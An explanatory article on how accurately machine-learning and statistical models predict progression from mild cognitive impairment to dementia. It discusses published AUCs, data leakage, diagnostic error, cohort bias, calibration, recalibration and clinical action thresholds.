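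The AUC of 0.92 is probably higher than it would be in patients with MCI alone, because 138 of the 347 patients had only subjective impairment, meaning that they had noticed a problem but clinicians had graded them below MCI. Only six of them developed dementia, compared with 78 of the 209 patients graded as having MCI. The two groups are easy to tell apart, which raises the AUC. A rule that predicted dementia for everyone with graded MCI would have identified 93% of the patients who developed it and correctly ruled out 50% of the others, giving an AUC of about 0.72 without machine learning. The AUC among the 209 patients with MCI would be more informative.

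Research clinics like these measure far more than an ordinary health service. In *A Multidisciplinary AI Board for Multimodal Dementia Characterization and Risk Assessment*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead used routine records from US health systems. Their system, CEREBRA, has separate AI agents for coded health records, doctors' notes and images. Each agent trains a model on its own kind of data and estimates the patient's risk. A language model then weighs these estimates and their supporting evidence to produce a final estimate.

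For people with a recorded diagnosis of MCI, CEREBRA had an AUC of 0.64 for dementia within one year, 0.67 within two and 0.70 within three. The higher figures in the paper, including an AUC of 0.80, are for people with no diagnosis of cognitive impairment at the start, among whom it is easier to predict who will develop dementia.

CEREBRA probably did worse than the models from research clinics for two reasons. First, it used only data from before the day of the first MCI diagnosis, so it had no results from tests that the diagnosis prompted. Second, its outcomes came from diagnosis codes and prescriptions, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge can be incomplete or wrongly dated. If a patient develops dementia and no doctor records it, a correct prediction counts as a false alarm, so some of the shortfall may come from the records used to judge the model. But a hospital running a model automatically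 on its existing records would have the same kind of data, so for that use 0.70 is a more realistic guide than 0.92.

In their meta-analysis, *Discriminative performance of externally validated dementia risk prediction models*, Stephan, Brain and colleagues (2026) pooled results for 14 models that other researchers had tested in new cohorts with all the original variables. The BDSI, a short risk score, had a pooled AUC of 0.72 for dementia of any type across 13 tests. RADaR had a higher pooled AUC of 0.83, but across only two tests.

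These figures do not apply to MCI patients, because Stephan and colleagues accepted only cohorts drawn from the general population, which include some people with MCI among many who are healthy. A score can do well in such a cohort by separating healthy people in their sixties from frail people in their eighties, which is little help at a memory clinic where every patient has measurable decline. In the meta-analysis, one simple score for the general population had 13 full tests in new cohorts, more than all the genuine outside tests of MCI models in Vermeulen and colleagues' review combined.

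### Do complex models beat simple ones?

More complex methods have not clearly improved performance. Vermeulen and colleagues reviewed 62 studies, 41 of which used machine learning, and found no difference in performance between the machine-learning models and the others. They also cite a direct comparison by Wang and colleagues, in which machine-learning models and Cox models for people with MCI performed almost equally well.

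The Gothenburg results can be compared directly because all 11 methods used the same patients and first-visit data. Ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of 0.85. Ridge regression, a variant that keeps the weights small, had the highest AUC, at 0.92. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, reached 0.91, and gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes, reached 0.89. With 54 measurements and only 84 converters, keeping the weights small in a simple formula helped at least as much as using a more flexible method.

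Whether more data help is a separate question, and the review can't answer it. Vermeulen and colleagues left out any study in which a model that combined several kinds of data failed to beat one that used a single kind, so the failures are missing from their sample. INTERCEPTOR is more useful here because Lombardo and colleagues report how well each test did on its own in the same cohort:

| Predictor of Alzheimer's dementia in INTERCEPTOR | Harrell's C |
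|---|---|
| APOE ε4 variant | 0.55 |
| EEG index | 0.59 |
| FDG-PET pattern typical of Alzheimer's disease | 0.63 |
| Volume of the left hippocampus on MRI | 0.66 |
| p-tau181 in spinal fluid | 0.69 |
| MMSE | 0.70 |
| Ratio of amyloid to p-tau181 in spinal fluid | 0.71 |
| Delayed recall in a memory test | 0.72 |
| Age, sex, family history and a questionnaire on daily activities | 0.72 |
| Full model, corrected for overfitting | 0.78 |

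A memory test did as well as any biomarker, and so did a model that used only age, sex, family history and answers about everyday tasks. The full model, which added the MMSE, spinal fluid, an MRI scan and an EEG, scored about six points higher than that simple model. The true gain may be slightly larger, because only the full model's figure was corrected for overfitting. FDG-PET, one of the most expensive tests, did not significantly improve the final model.

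An individual patient can still gain more from the extra tests than the averages suggest. Lombardo and colleagues published their formula, which a doctor could work out on paper:

three-year risk = 1 − 0.139^(e^B)

B is a weighted sum of the patient's eight measurements. For example, a woman of 74 has a family history of dementia, an MMSE of 25 and a score of 10 on the daily activities questionnaire, where higher scores mean more difficulty. If her spinal fluid, hippocampus and EEG results match the average for patients who did not develop Alzheimer's dementia, the formula gives a risk of 37%. If they match the average for those who did, it gives 58%. The threshold for high risk is 44%, so these results would determine her risk group. If her other measurements put her far from the threshold, the same results would change her predicted risk but not her risk group.

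In the Gothenburg data, a single memory test also appears to provide much of the best model's accuracy. Patients who stayed free of dementia recalled an average of 8.3 words from a list after 30 minutes, compared with 3.6 for those who developed it. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, that gap corresponds to an AUC of about 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the best model with all 54 measurements. Both figures are higher than they would be in a group where everyone had MCI, because some of the patients had only subjective impairment.

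Blood tests for p-tau217 are a stronger alternative to the large models, because one blood sample is much cheaper and easier to obtain than a scan and a lumbar puncture. Jack and colleagues judged some of these tests as accurate as spinal fluid tests at detecting Alzheimer's disease, but detecting the disease is different from predicting dementia within three years. In INTERCEPTOR, only 35% of patients with an abnormal ratio of two forms of amyloid in spinal fluid developed Alzheimer's dementia, so a blood test that perfectly reproduced the spinal fluid result would predict dementia no better.

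The exact level of p-tau217 might predict more than a positive or negative result does. In INTERCEPTOR, the measured level of a biomarker usually predicted conversion at least as well as a standard cut-off. However, the Italian and Swedish teams both measured an older marker, p-tau181, in spinal fluid, and Liu and colleagues say only that a future version of CEREBRA could include blood p-tau217. None of these three studies therefore shows that a large model would predict better than p-tau217 combined with age and a memory test, which is the comparison that matters most to a clinic deciding what to buy.

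None of the three teams compared its model with a radiologist's judgement either. Radiologists can rate shrinkage of the hippocampus by eye on a scan the patient has already had, at little extra cost. The Italian and American teams measured brain volumes with software, and the Swedish team did not include brain imaging among its predictors.

Doctors also have information about their patients that a model lacks, so a model that predicts dementia better than a single test may still add little to a specialist's opinion. The evidence on this is limited and mixed. Vermeulen and colleagues describe a study by Bruun and colleagues in which clinicians used a prediction tool, and over an average of 1.7 years their overall accuracy in predicting the course of the disease did not change. Results were better for CEREBRA, another system, in a small experiment with three neurologists and three primary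 care doctors. Each judged the three-year dementia risk of 40 patients, half of them with the system's help, and accuracy was 66% without help and 83% with it. But CEREBRA's developers ran the experiment, and they used past cases divided equally between high and low risk, whereas a memory clinic sees many patients in between.

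## Why can published accuracy figures be too high?

Published accuracy figures for dementia prediction models can be too high because of mistakes in the analysis, problems with the diagnosis the model has to predict, or the choice of people in the data. Of these, the effect of mistakes in the analysis is the best measured. An audit of one model found that they had raised its AUC from about 0.86 to 0.93. Even the corrected figure is probably higher than the model would achieve among patients at a first appointment.

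### How information about the outcome reaches a model

Data leakage means that information about the outcome reaches a model in a way that would be impossible in real use. Bondade (2026), in *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, measured its effect in 741 ADNI participants with MCI, 240 of whom converted. Bondade first analysed the data without precautions and then corrected the mistakes one at a time. Each row of the table includes the corrections above it:

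| Version of the analysis | AUC |
|---|---|
| No corrections | 0.934 |
| Same four-year follow-up limit for everyone | 0.833 |
| Only visits before the dementia diagnosis | 0.852 |
| Measurements rescaled with training patients only | 0.857 |
| All corrections | 0.859 |

The difference between the top and bottom rows would matter in a clinic. Under the assumptions used earlier to compare AUCs of 0.75 and 0.90, about 72% of positive predictions would be right at an AUC of 0.934, and about 60% at 0.859.

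The follow-up limit had the largest effect. One participant might develop dementia after two years, while another stays stable and keeps attending for nine. The model's inputs include the number of visits, so it can distinguish these two people by the length of their records. A doctor seeing a new patient doesn't have that information. The limit may also have made the task legitimately harder, if people who developed dementia after year four now counted as non-converters.

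Including data from visits after the diagnosis is a more obvious leak. If a woman develops dementia in year two and the model also uses her test scores from year three, it is detecting dementia she already has.

Rescaling can also leak information from the test patients, though less obviously. Models often use a measurement's distance from the average, such as how far a person's hippocampal volume is from the average volume. If researchers calculate that average from everyone, the test patients' scans help to set it. This leak did not visibly inflate accuracy here, since the AUC rose by 0.005 after the correction, little more than the variation between repeated runs.

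Data also leak when the same person is in both the training and test sets. ADNI has recruited in several phases, and someone who joined in the first could reappear in a later one. Bondade compared participants' ID numbers to rule this out.

With brain scans, this kind of overlap can greatly inflate accuracy. One MRI scan consists of many slices, and some researchers have divided the slices at random between training and testing. A model can then recognise a particular brain without learning anything about the disease. Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, reviewed 44 studies of neural networks, most of which diagnosed current disease rather than predicting conversion. Accuracy was 66 to 90% in the 27 studies that clearly kept each person's data together, and 95 to 99% in the six with a high risk of leakage. In an experiment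 by Yagis and colleagues, accuracy on the same data fell from 94% to 66% when no person's slices were used in both training and testing. *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* lists published examples of the mistake, including a study of 36 people that reported 96% accuracy.

This mistake has become rarer. Young and colleagues rated 9.5% of the studies from 2022 and 2023 as high risk. The figure for 2016 to 2019 was 66.7%, but that is only two of three studies.

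### Is the corrected figure right?

In the audit, removing visits after the diagnosis raised the AUC from 0.833 to 0.852, although it should have lowered it by taking away information about the outcome. The correction probably created a new leak. It ends a converter's record at the diagnosis, while the record of someone who stays stable can run for the full four years. The number of visits was still one of the model's 76 inputs, so a short record could indicate conversion.

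The model's most influential input has the same weakness. It is a measure of how irregularly a person's results change, called persistence entropy. Bondade treats each visit as a point in a space with 12 dimensions, one for each test score or brain volume. The method links the points, closest first, until all are connected. With n visits there are n − 1 links, and if pᵢ is each link's share of their total length:

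entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The highest possible value for n visits is ln(n − 1), reached when all links are equally long. This maximum is 0.69 for three visits and 1.79 for seven, so people with more visits can score higher regardless of how their disease progresses. In the paper's illustration, the converter has two links and the non-converter has six.

Bondade tried to correct for this by dividing the entropy by ln(n + 1). The AUC of the measure alone fell only slightly, from 0.704 to 0.688, which Bondade takes as evidence that most of the signal is real. But the division does not remove the problem, because the highest possible value still rises from 0.50 with three visits to 0.86 with seven.

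Adjusting for record length also weakens the biological evidence. People with more copies of the APOE ε4 variant had lower entropy, with a correlation of −0.19. After adjustment for the number of visits and the length of follow-up, the correlation was 0.06 and no longer statistically significant. Among pairs of people with equal numbers of visits, it was −0.13, so record length may not explain the whole link.

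The model uses data from later visits, so even without these problems the figure of 0.859 would not apply to a forecast made at a first appointment. The AUC was 0.804 with two visits per person and 0.856 with all visits. The two-visit figure is closer to what a clinic could expect early on, but it excludes the people who developed dementia fastest. The study required two visits before the diagnosis, and anyone who had dementia at the first follow-up had only one.

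Bondade also trained the model on ADNI's first phase and tested it on later participants, getting an AUC of 0.879. This is good evidence that the model did not overfit to one group of people. However, the later participants' records also stopped at conversion, so the model could still have used record length to predict who converted.

Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, explain why it is risky to select records by how long before the outcome they were made. They trained models to predict childbirth from insurance claims, using one month of records from three months before each delivery. The women were already pregnant by then, so their records contained many signs of pregnancy, and the models did well on test records chosen in the same way. When the researchers instead used everyone's January records to predict who would give birth that year,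 performance fell sharply. Many of the women who gave birth late in the year had not been pregnant in January, or had only just conceived. A neural network had beaten logistic regression on the artificial task but did worse than it on the realistic one.

Some dementia researchers have mistakenly used the date of diagnosis to choose which visit's data to give a model for people who later developed dementia. A clinic cannot do this because it does not know the date of a future diagnosis. Ansart, Epelbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting the progression of mild cognitive impairment using machine learning*, found this problem in 5.6% of the 234 experiments they reviewed. For example, a team might use the scan from three years before diagnosis for each person who developed dementia and the first available scan for everyone else.

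A sound test picks a date and predicts what happens next to everyone who still has MCI at that point, using only what doctors knew by then. Bondade reports an analysis of this type at four dates in the first two years, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.98 for conversion in the following year, and attributes the high figures to predicting only a short time ahead. The figures are meaningful only if the model used no data from after the chosen date, and Bondade does not specify whether this was the case.

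### Choosing inputs and leaving out patients

Researchers often start with far more measurements than they need and keep the most useful ones. One study in the review by Vermeulen and colleagues started with over 1.8 million, taken from the individual points of MRI scans. If the team uses all its patients to choose the measurements, it can no longer test the model fairly on any of them. Suppose 1,000 measurements have nothing to do with dementia. By chance, about 50 will differ between converters and non-converters at the usual 5% level of significance. A model that uses those 50 will seem to work in the same patients, even if the team trains it on some and tests it on others, because the team used the test patients' data to choose the 50.

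Bondade measured this effect too. A model with the 20 best inputs had an AUC of 0.866 when those inputs were chosen using data from the test patients, and 0.840 when they were not. Bondade treats 0.840 as the main result. Part of the difference may be because the stricter method used data from only 60% of the training patients to choose the inputs.

Such mistakes were common in older work. Ansart and colleagues found that 26.5% of articles had used the test patients to train the model, choose inputs or adjust settings. Flaws of all kinds affected 36.4% of experiments with an AUC of 0.75 or more, compared with 18.5% of those with a lower AUC. Reported AUCs converged on about 0.75 as the number of participants grew, which agrees with the largest tests on new cohorts.

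News reports can also overstate what a sound analysis supports. In 2018, Fox News reported, based on a study of brain scans by Ding and colleagues, that AI could predict Alzheimer's disease six years earlier than doctors. Ansart and colleagues point out that the study counted participants as free of Alzheimer's disease if they did not have it at their last examination, even if that was less than six years after the scan, so some might have developed it by year six. Of the experiments in the review, 22.6% did not set a prediction horizon. Most of the review's experiments that used ADNI and predicted less than three years ahead were no more accurate than predicting that nobody would convert.

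Accuracy figures can also be too high because studies leave out people with incomplete data. Vermeulen and colleagues found that researchers had often included only participants with complete measurements, good-quality scans or full follow-up. Three of the 18 studies that Chen, Qian and colleagues (2022) reviewed in *Prediction Models for Conversion From Mild Cognitive Impairment to Alzheimer's Disease* had dropped people with missing data. Readers often cannot tell whether this happened, since 72% of the studies that Young and colleagues reviewed did not explain how they handled missing data.

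People with missing data may well be harder to predict. Someone might skip a scan because of a pacemaker, or miss a visit because of depression, a fall or worsening memory. An AUC calculated only from participants with complete data doesn't measure how well a model predicts dementia in these patients, whom a clinic also has to care for. Instead of excluding them, researchers can fill the gaps with estimates. In Bondade's data, a simple way of doing this and a more elaborate one gave AUCs within 0.003 of each other.

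### Test scores that are also part of the diagnosis

The outcome in these studies is a clinician's diagnosis, and clinicians use some of the same tests as the models. Vermeulen and colleagues report that the MMSE, the CDR or both were often model inputs as well as part of the criteria for Alzheimer's dementia. To enter ADNI with MCI, participants needed an MMSE of 24 to 30 and a CDR of 0.5, according to *Prediction of Conversion from Mild Cognitive Impairment to Alzheimer's Disease*. Many studies list an MMSE of 20 to 26 and a CDR of 0.5 or 1 among their criteria for Alzheimer's dementia. Someone who starts with an MMSE of 27 needs to lose only one point to reach that range, while someone who starts with 30 needs to lose four. The first MMSE score therefore predicts the diagnosis partly because it shows how close the person already is to the cut-off.

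The two sets of criteria also overlap, since a person with an MMSE of 25 and a CDR of 0.5 can meet either. *An MRI-Derived Definition of MCI-to-AD Conversion* (2011) reports that most of the ADNI participants with Alzheimer's dementia in its experiments started with a CDR of 0.5 and stayed there, as did most of those with MCI. Clinicians therefore have to use their judgment to tell the two groups apart. Some early studies avoided this by counting any rise in the CDR as conversion, but a model that uses the CDR as an input is then predicting a later value of the same score.

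A model can legitimately use an early test score to predict a later diagnosis. A patient who already scores poorly is closer to dementia, and a doctor would want to take that into account. But a high AUC may then reflect how far the symptoms have progressed and provide little information about the underlying disease. This problem is worse if the model uses scores from around the time of diagnosis, as in the Gothenburg study's two-year data.

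Bondade tested for overlap between the model's inputs and the diagnosis by removing the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR) from all inputs. The AUC fell only from 0.859 to 0.849, which shows that the model did not depend on the CDR. But the test did not rule out overlap, because the model still had the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) and a questionnaire on daily activities, and loss of independence in daily life separates dementia from MCI.

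Researchers can protect scans and laboratory tests from this problem by hiding the results from the people who make the diagnosis, as the INTERCEPTOR team did. Vermeulen and colleagues often could not tell whether a study had done so. Some overlap between cognitive tests and the diagnosis is unavoidable, because diagnosing dementia requires knowing how well the patient thinks and copes.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

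Trudel, Therriault and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior cortical atrophy and logopenic variant primary progressive aphasia*, compared clinical diagnoses with autopsies at US research centres and found that 20.2% of people diagnosed with Alzheimer's dementia did not have enough Alzheimer's pathology to support the diagnosis. The share was 23.8% when symptoms had begun late in life and 6.9% when they had begun early. In a separate group of living patients with the usual memory-led form, 25 of 32 had both amyloid and tau on PET scans.

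German data are similar. Vöglein, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis in neurodegenerative diseases*, found that autopsy confirmed 75% of 136 clinical diagnoses of Alzheimer's disease. When doctors had disagreed over time, the researchers used the correct diagnosis if anyone had made it, which raises the figure. But the autopsies date from 1993 to 2017, before biomarker tests were widespread, and diagnosis may have improved since.

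Many of the people in the US autopsy study had advanced dementia at their last visit, whereas prediction models are judged on the first diagnosis. *On gaps of clinical diagnosis of dementia subtypes* gives results for the mildest stage, a CDR of 0.5. Of 621 people with a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease at that stage, autopsy later showed:

| Pathology at autopsy | People |
|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease without Lewy body disease | 298 (48%) |
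| Both Alzheimer's and Lewy body disease | 200 (32%) |
| No Alzheimer's disease | 123 (20%) |

Some of this pathology may have developed after the visit. Still, fewer than half had Alzheimer's disease without Lewy body disease, and doctors often miss the Lewy bodies. *Towards optimizing the diagnosis of Lewy body dementia* reports that 601 of 1,020 people with Lewy bodies in the outer layer of the brain were never diagnosed with Lewy body disease while alive. Doctors had diagnosed 483 of the 601 with Alzheimer's disease.

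Other conditions can also cause symptoms like those of Alzheimer's dementia. Trudel and colleagues found that 31% of people with late-onset symptoms and a mistaken diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia had a disorder of the protein TDP-43, which affects the brain's memory regions. They also found blood vessel damage in 98%, but they counted any such damage, whether or not it caused the dementia.

Wrong diagnoses make accuracy figures too high when the model and the doctor make the same error. For example, a model may predict Alzheimer's dementia in a patient with Lewy body disease because of a poor memory score, and a doctor may later diagnose it because of the same memory problems. The prediction then counts as correct although the patient does not have Alzheimer's disease. Random diagnostic errors make a model look worse, because some correct predictions count as mistakes.

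Wrong diagnoses can greatly reduce the share of positive predictions that are right. In the earlier example of a clinic where 40% of patients convert, 320 of 470 positive predictions (68%) were right. If the outcome was a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia and 20% of those diagnoses were wrong, only about 256 of the 470 patients (54%) would develop dementia and have Alzheimer's disease. An amyloid test before treatment would show that many of the others don't have Alzheimer's disease. Patients who don't have the test could plan for the wrong disease.

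Accuracy figures may also be too high when many participants return to normal cognition. Studies that divide everyone into converters and non-converters count these people as non-converters, along with people whose MCI persists. Those who recover may be easier to tell from converters, because some never had a progressive disease, so a large number of them could raise the AUC. Leaving them out would not solve the problem, because a clinic cannot know in advance who will recover. The problem is small in a clinic like Barcelona's, where 3.4% returned to normal, and potentially large in a community like Hisayama, where 31.3% did.

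### Who is in the data

ADNI participants differ from ordinary patients in ways that could make prediction easier. Vermeulen and colleagues report that 85% have higher education, whereas the patients in Barcelona and Hisayama typically had far fewer years of schooling. Education affects test scores as well as disease, so a patient who left school at 14 may score low without being ill, while a retired professor may score well despite considerable decline. A model built on people with similar schooling has had little data from which to learn to separate the effects of education and disease.

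The evidence on ethnicity is just as narrow. Most ADNI participants are white, and all the external tests in Vermeulen and colleagues' review used North American or European cohorts. The review includes models from South Korea and Japan, but their developers tested them only on their own cohorts. Those results show that prediction is possible in those countries, but not whether a model built on ADNI would work there.

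ADNI excluded people with other illnesses that could explain poor memory, although Vermeulen and colleagues estimate that 40% of dementia results from a primary disease other than Alzheimer's. A model may therefore be less reliable in a memory clinic, where some patients have had strokes or have other conditions that affect the tests and scans it uses to detect Alzheimer's. Positive predictions are also less reliable in the community, where fewer people with mild cognitive impairment develop dementia.

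A wide range of severity can also raise the AUC, as it probably did in Gothenburg. ADNI divides MCI into early and late forms, and Bondade cites yearly conversion rates of 2 to 3% for early MCI and 15 to 18% for late MCI. In Bondade's data, 87.9% of the converters had late MCI at the start, compared with 50.1% of the others. Simply predicting conversion for everyone with late MCI would give an AUC of about 0.69 without any machine learning. At a clinic where nearly all patients have late MCI, this distinction would do little to raise the AUC.

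### Do the models make more mistakes in some groups?

Young and colleagues found that 95% of the studies they reviewed never discussed whether their models were biased against particular groups. Bondade is an exception. Its model missed 18.6% of the men who converted (about 27 of 146) and 15.8% of the women (about 15 of 94). The 95% confidence intervals were 12.5 to 25.2% for men and 8.9 to 22.8% for women, so the data are compatible with no difference or a fairly large one.

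The share of converters that the model missed differed by at most 9.2 percentage points across seven groups defined by sex, ethnicity and race. Bondade compares this favourably with a 28-point gap in earlier work, but several of the racial groups had fewer than 30 people. In a group of 30, about ten would convert. If the model missed two of them, the estimated share missed would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 56%, which is too wide to show whether the model is fair.

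The same applies to people with little schooling, whom Bondade did not analyse separately. The participants averaged 16 years of education, with a standard deviation of just under three, so very few can have had nine years or fewer. To estimate a miss rate of 20% to within ten percentage points, researchers would need about 60 converters in a group. At the conversion rate in these data, that would require roughly 190 people with MCI.

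## When is a predicted risk accurate enough to act on?

A model with a high AUC ranks patients well by their risk of dementia, but the risk it gives each patient can still be wrong. Before acting on a predicted risk, a clinic also needs to know whether about half of the patients with a predicted risk of 50% develop dementia, and whether using the predictions does more good than treating all patients the same way.

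### Good ranking, wrong risks

Suppose a model predicts a 50% risk of dementia within three years for 500 people with MCI and an 80% risk for another 500, but only 20% of the first group and 50% of the second develop it. The model has correctly identified the higher-risk group, and its AUC is 0.66, the same as if it had predicted 20% and 50%. But patients in both groups are told a risk that is 30 percentage points too high.

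Errors like this affect who gets treated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two cardiovascular risk models on 2 million British patients. Their AUCs were almost identical, at 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual threshold of 20% risk over ten years, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment. The other model, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

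### How to measure calibration

Two common measures of calibration, the intercept and the slope, use odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a risk of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The natural logarithm of the odds is called the logit.

The calibration intercept shows whether risks are too high or too low on average. It is the value of a that best fits the patients' outcomes in this equation:

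logit(actual risk) = a + logit(predicted risk)

The ideal intercept is 0. A negative intercept means the predictions are too high on average, and a positive one means they are too low. In the example, each group's actual odds are a quarter of the predicted odds, so the intercept is ln(0.25), or −1.39.

The calibration slope shows whether the predictions are spread out by the right amount. It is b in a second equation:

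logit(actual risk) = c + b × logit(predicted risk)

The ideal calibration slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with risks too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients. This often happens when a model is overfitted. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close together. The slope in the example is exactly 1 because the model predicts the gap between the groups correctly and gets only the overall level of risk wrong.

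The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, with conversion counted as 1 and no conversion as 0. Lower is better, and the score reflects ranking as well as calibration. Because it depends on how many patients convert, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, also describe a scaled version:

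scaled Brier score = 1 − (Brier score / score from giving everyone the average risk)

On this scale, 0 means no better than predicting the average risk for everyone, and 1 means perfect prediction. In the example, 35% of all patients convert, and predicting 35% for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.228. The model's Brier score is 0.295, which is worse. Predicting the correct risks of 20% and 50% would give a score of 0.205.

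A model can have an ideal calibration intercept and slope and still give wrong predictions in part of its risk range. A calibration curve, which plots the share of patients who develop dementia against their predicted risk, can show such errors. The 2019 paper cites a suggested minimum for this curve of 200 patients who develop dementia and 200 who don't. If 17.8% of a clinic's patients develop dementia, the clinic would need more than 1,100 patients to reach that minimum.

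Few researchers have checked calibration in MCI. Only nine of the 62 studies that Vermeulen and colleagues reviewed reported any measure of it. Seven gave a calibration curve and described it as good, and two gave a single number. Only one of the nine, the largest of the van Maurik studies, checked calibration in a cohort not used to train the model.

*Predicting Progression from Mild Cognitive Impairment to Alzheimer's Dementia* (Korolev, Symonds and Bozoki, 2016) reports a single number for the agreement between predicted and actual risks: 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect. That figure comes from cross-validation within the first phase of the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), where 139 of the study's 259 participants developed Alzheimer's dementia within three years. The result is little evidence of how accurate the predicted risks would be in a clinic where far fewer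 patients do.

### What happened when fewer people converted

In Bondade's test on later ADNI participants, 17.8% of the 411 people converted to dementia, compared with 50.6% of the 330 first-phase participants in the training data. The AUC remained high, at 0.873 for the random forest version, but the calibration slope was 2.06.

On the standard reading, a slope above 1 means that the predicted risks are too close together, but Bondade calls these predictions overconfident, meaning too extreme. For example, someone with a predicted risk of 60% has 3.5 times the predicted odds of someone at 30%, but with a slope of 2.06, their actual odds differ by a factor of about 13. The slope was already 1.23 in cross-validation, so the new cohort was not the only cause. A random forest averages many decision trees, which tends to pull predictions towards the middle.

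The fall in the conversion rate causes a separate error. A model trained on a group in which half convert will tend to overestimate the average risk in a group in which fewer than one in five do. Bondade does not report a calibration intercept for the later participants, but the Brier score gives an idea of the combined effect of the errors, and it was 0.140 in the 206 later participants used for a further test. If 17.8% of them converted, giving everyone a risk of 17.8% would have scored 0.146. The scaled Brier score was therefore only about 0.04, although the AUC in the same people was 0.851.

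Bondade also reports that the random forest passed the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, a traditional check of calibration, in cross-validation. This is weak evidence that the model is well calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) advise against the test because it often misses errors and does not show their size or direction.

### Correcting for a different conversion rate

A clinic that knows its own conversion rate can adjust a model's predictions without retraining it. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of conversion are the odds for the whole group multiplied by a factor that depends on the patient's measurements. If only the group's odds have changed, the correction is:

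corrected odds = predicted odds × (new group's odds / old group's odds)

In Bondade's data, the odds were 0.506/0.494, or 1.02, in the old group and 0.178/0.822, or 0.22, in the new group. The ratio of new to old odds is 0.21. Multiplying the odds of a predicted risk by this ratio adjusts it for the new group. A predicted risk of 50% has odds of 1, which become 0.21, or a risk of about 17%. Likewise, 80% becomes 46% and 20% becomes 5%.

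The correction assumes that converters in the new group resemble converters in the old one, and that non-converters resemble the old non-converters. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the example of a disease that becomes more or less common but presents in the same way. ADNI probably doesn't meet this condition, because it began recruiting people with early MCI only after its first phase. Their milder symptoms already lead the model to predict lower risks. Correcting for the whole fall in the conversion rate would count part of that fall twice and could make the predicted risks too low.

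The correction can also be too small. Sadatsafavi, Tavakoli and Safari (2021), in *Minding non-collapsibility of odds-ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models*, consider patients whose measurements have not changed but whose odds are all lower by the same factor. In their example, half the patients have a true risk of 10% and half a risk of 50%, while the model predicts 14% and 60%. Multiplying each patient's predicted odds by 0.67 would correct every prediction. But a clinic that compared only the average predicted and actual risks would calculate a factor of 0.73, which leaves the predictions too high. This error grows as the model's predictions become more widely spread.

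A clinic cannot tell from the two conversion rates alone which of these situations it is in. The correction also does not change the spread of the predictions, so the slope in Bondade's test would still be 2.06.

### Recalibrating on local patients

To correct both the level and the spread, a clinic needs to know the outcomes of some of its own patients. Platt scaling, also called logistic recalibration, uses these outcomes to estimate c and b in the slope equation, then applies the equation to new patients' predictions. It leaves the ranking of patients by risk unchanged as long as b is positive.

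Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits the outcomes with a line of any shape that never falls as the predicted risk rises. This can correct errors that affect only part of the range of predicted risks, but in a small sample the line easily follows chance patterns.

Bondade fitted both methods to 205 of the later participants and tested them on the other 206:

| | Brier score | Calibration slope |
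|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.140 | 1.716 |
| Platt scaling | 0.117 | 0.681 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.120 | 0.140 |

Platt scaling greatly improved the scaled Brier score, from about 0.04 to about 0.20. However, it overcorrected the spread of the predictions, which went from too close together to too extreme. Bondade points out that the 95% confidence interval for the new calibration slope, 0.448 to 1.002, includes the ideal value of 1. But it barely includes 1, and it also includes values that would mean the predicted risks are far too extreme.

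The small sample is the likely reason. If Bondade used the usual form of Platt scaling, b was about 2.5 when fitted to the first half of the participants, but about 1.7 would have fit the second half. Each half had only about 37 converters, so a difference of this size is not surprising.

Isotonic regression did much worse on the spread. Its slope of 0.140 means the predictions were far too extreme, and Bondade describes the result as overcorrected. This also suggests that Bondade calculated the slope in the standard way and mislabelled only the original 2.06.

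Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, gives a better idea of how many patients recalibration needs. The study used simulated patients, whose true risks are known, unlike those of real patients, and four clinical datasets, none on dementia. In one of these datasets, 80% of the stroke patients used to build the models died or became dependent, compared with 55% of those used to test them. Recalibrating the models with Platt scaling on 500 local patients reduced the average error in predicted risk from 20–22 percentage points to about two.

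Recalibrating on only 100 local patients often made the simulated predictions worse, in one case raising the average error from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Isotonic regression was the worst method with both 100 and 500 patients. Recalibrating on 500 patients still made predictions slightly worse when the model had been trained on 3,000 people from the same population, because they were already more accurate than a small sample could make them. Ebrahim therefore recommends Platt scaling on at least 500 local patients if they come from a different population than the training sample or if that sample was small.

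Few memory clinics could collect that many on their own. The 19 clinics in the INTERCEPTOR study together had 351 patients in the final analysis. A clinic that starts today would also wait three years for three-year outcomes. Clinics could pool their data, or use old records if patients and diagnostic practice have not changed much since.

### The risk at which to act

Even a perfectly calibrated risk does not tell a doctor what to do. That depends on how much good it does to act on someone who would develop dementia, and how much harm to act on someone who would not. Call these amounts B and H. For a patient with risk p, acting is worthwhile on average if:

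p × B > (1 − p) × H

Rearranging gives the action threshold:

threshold = H / (H + B)

If the benefit of acting on a correct prediction is four times the harm of acting on a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1/5, or 20%. Different decisions need different thresholds, because a false alarm does much more harm when it leads someone to sell a house than when it leads to an extra appointment. A clinic could reasonably use the same model with a threshold of 10% for the appointment and 60% for the house sale.

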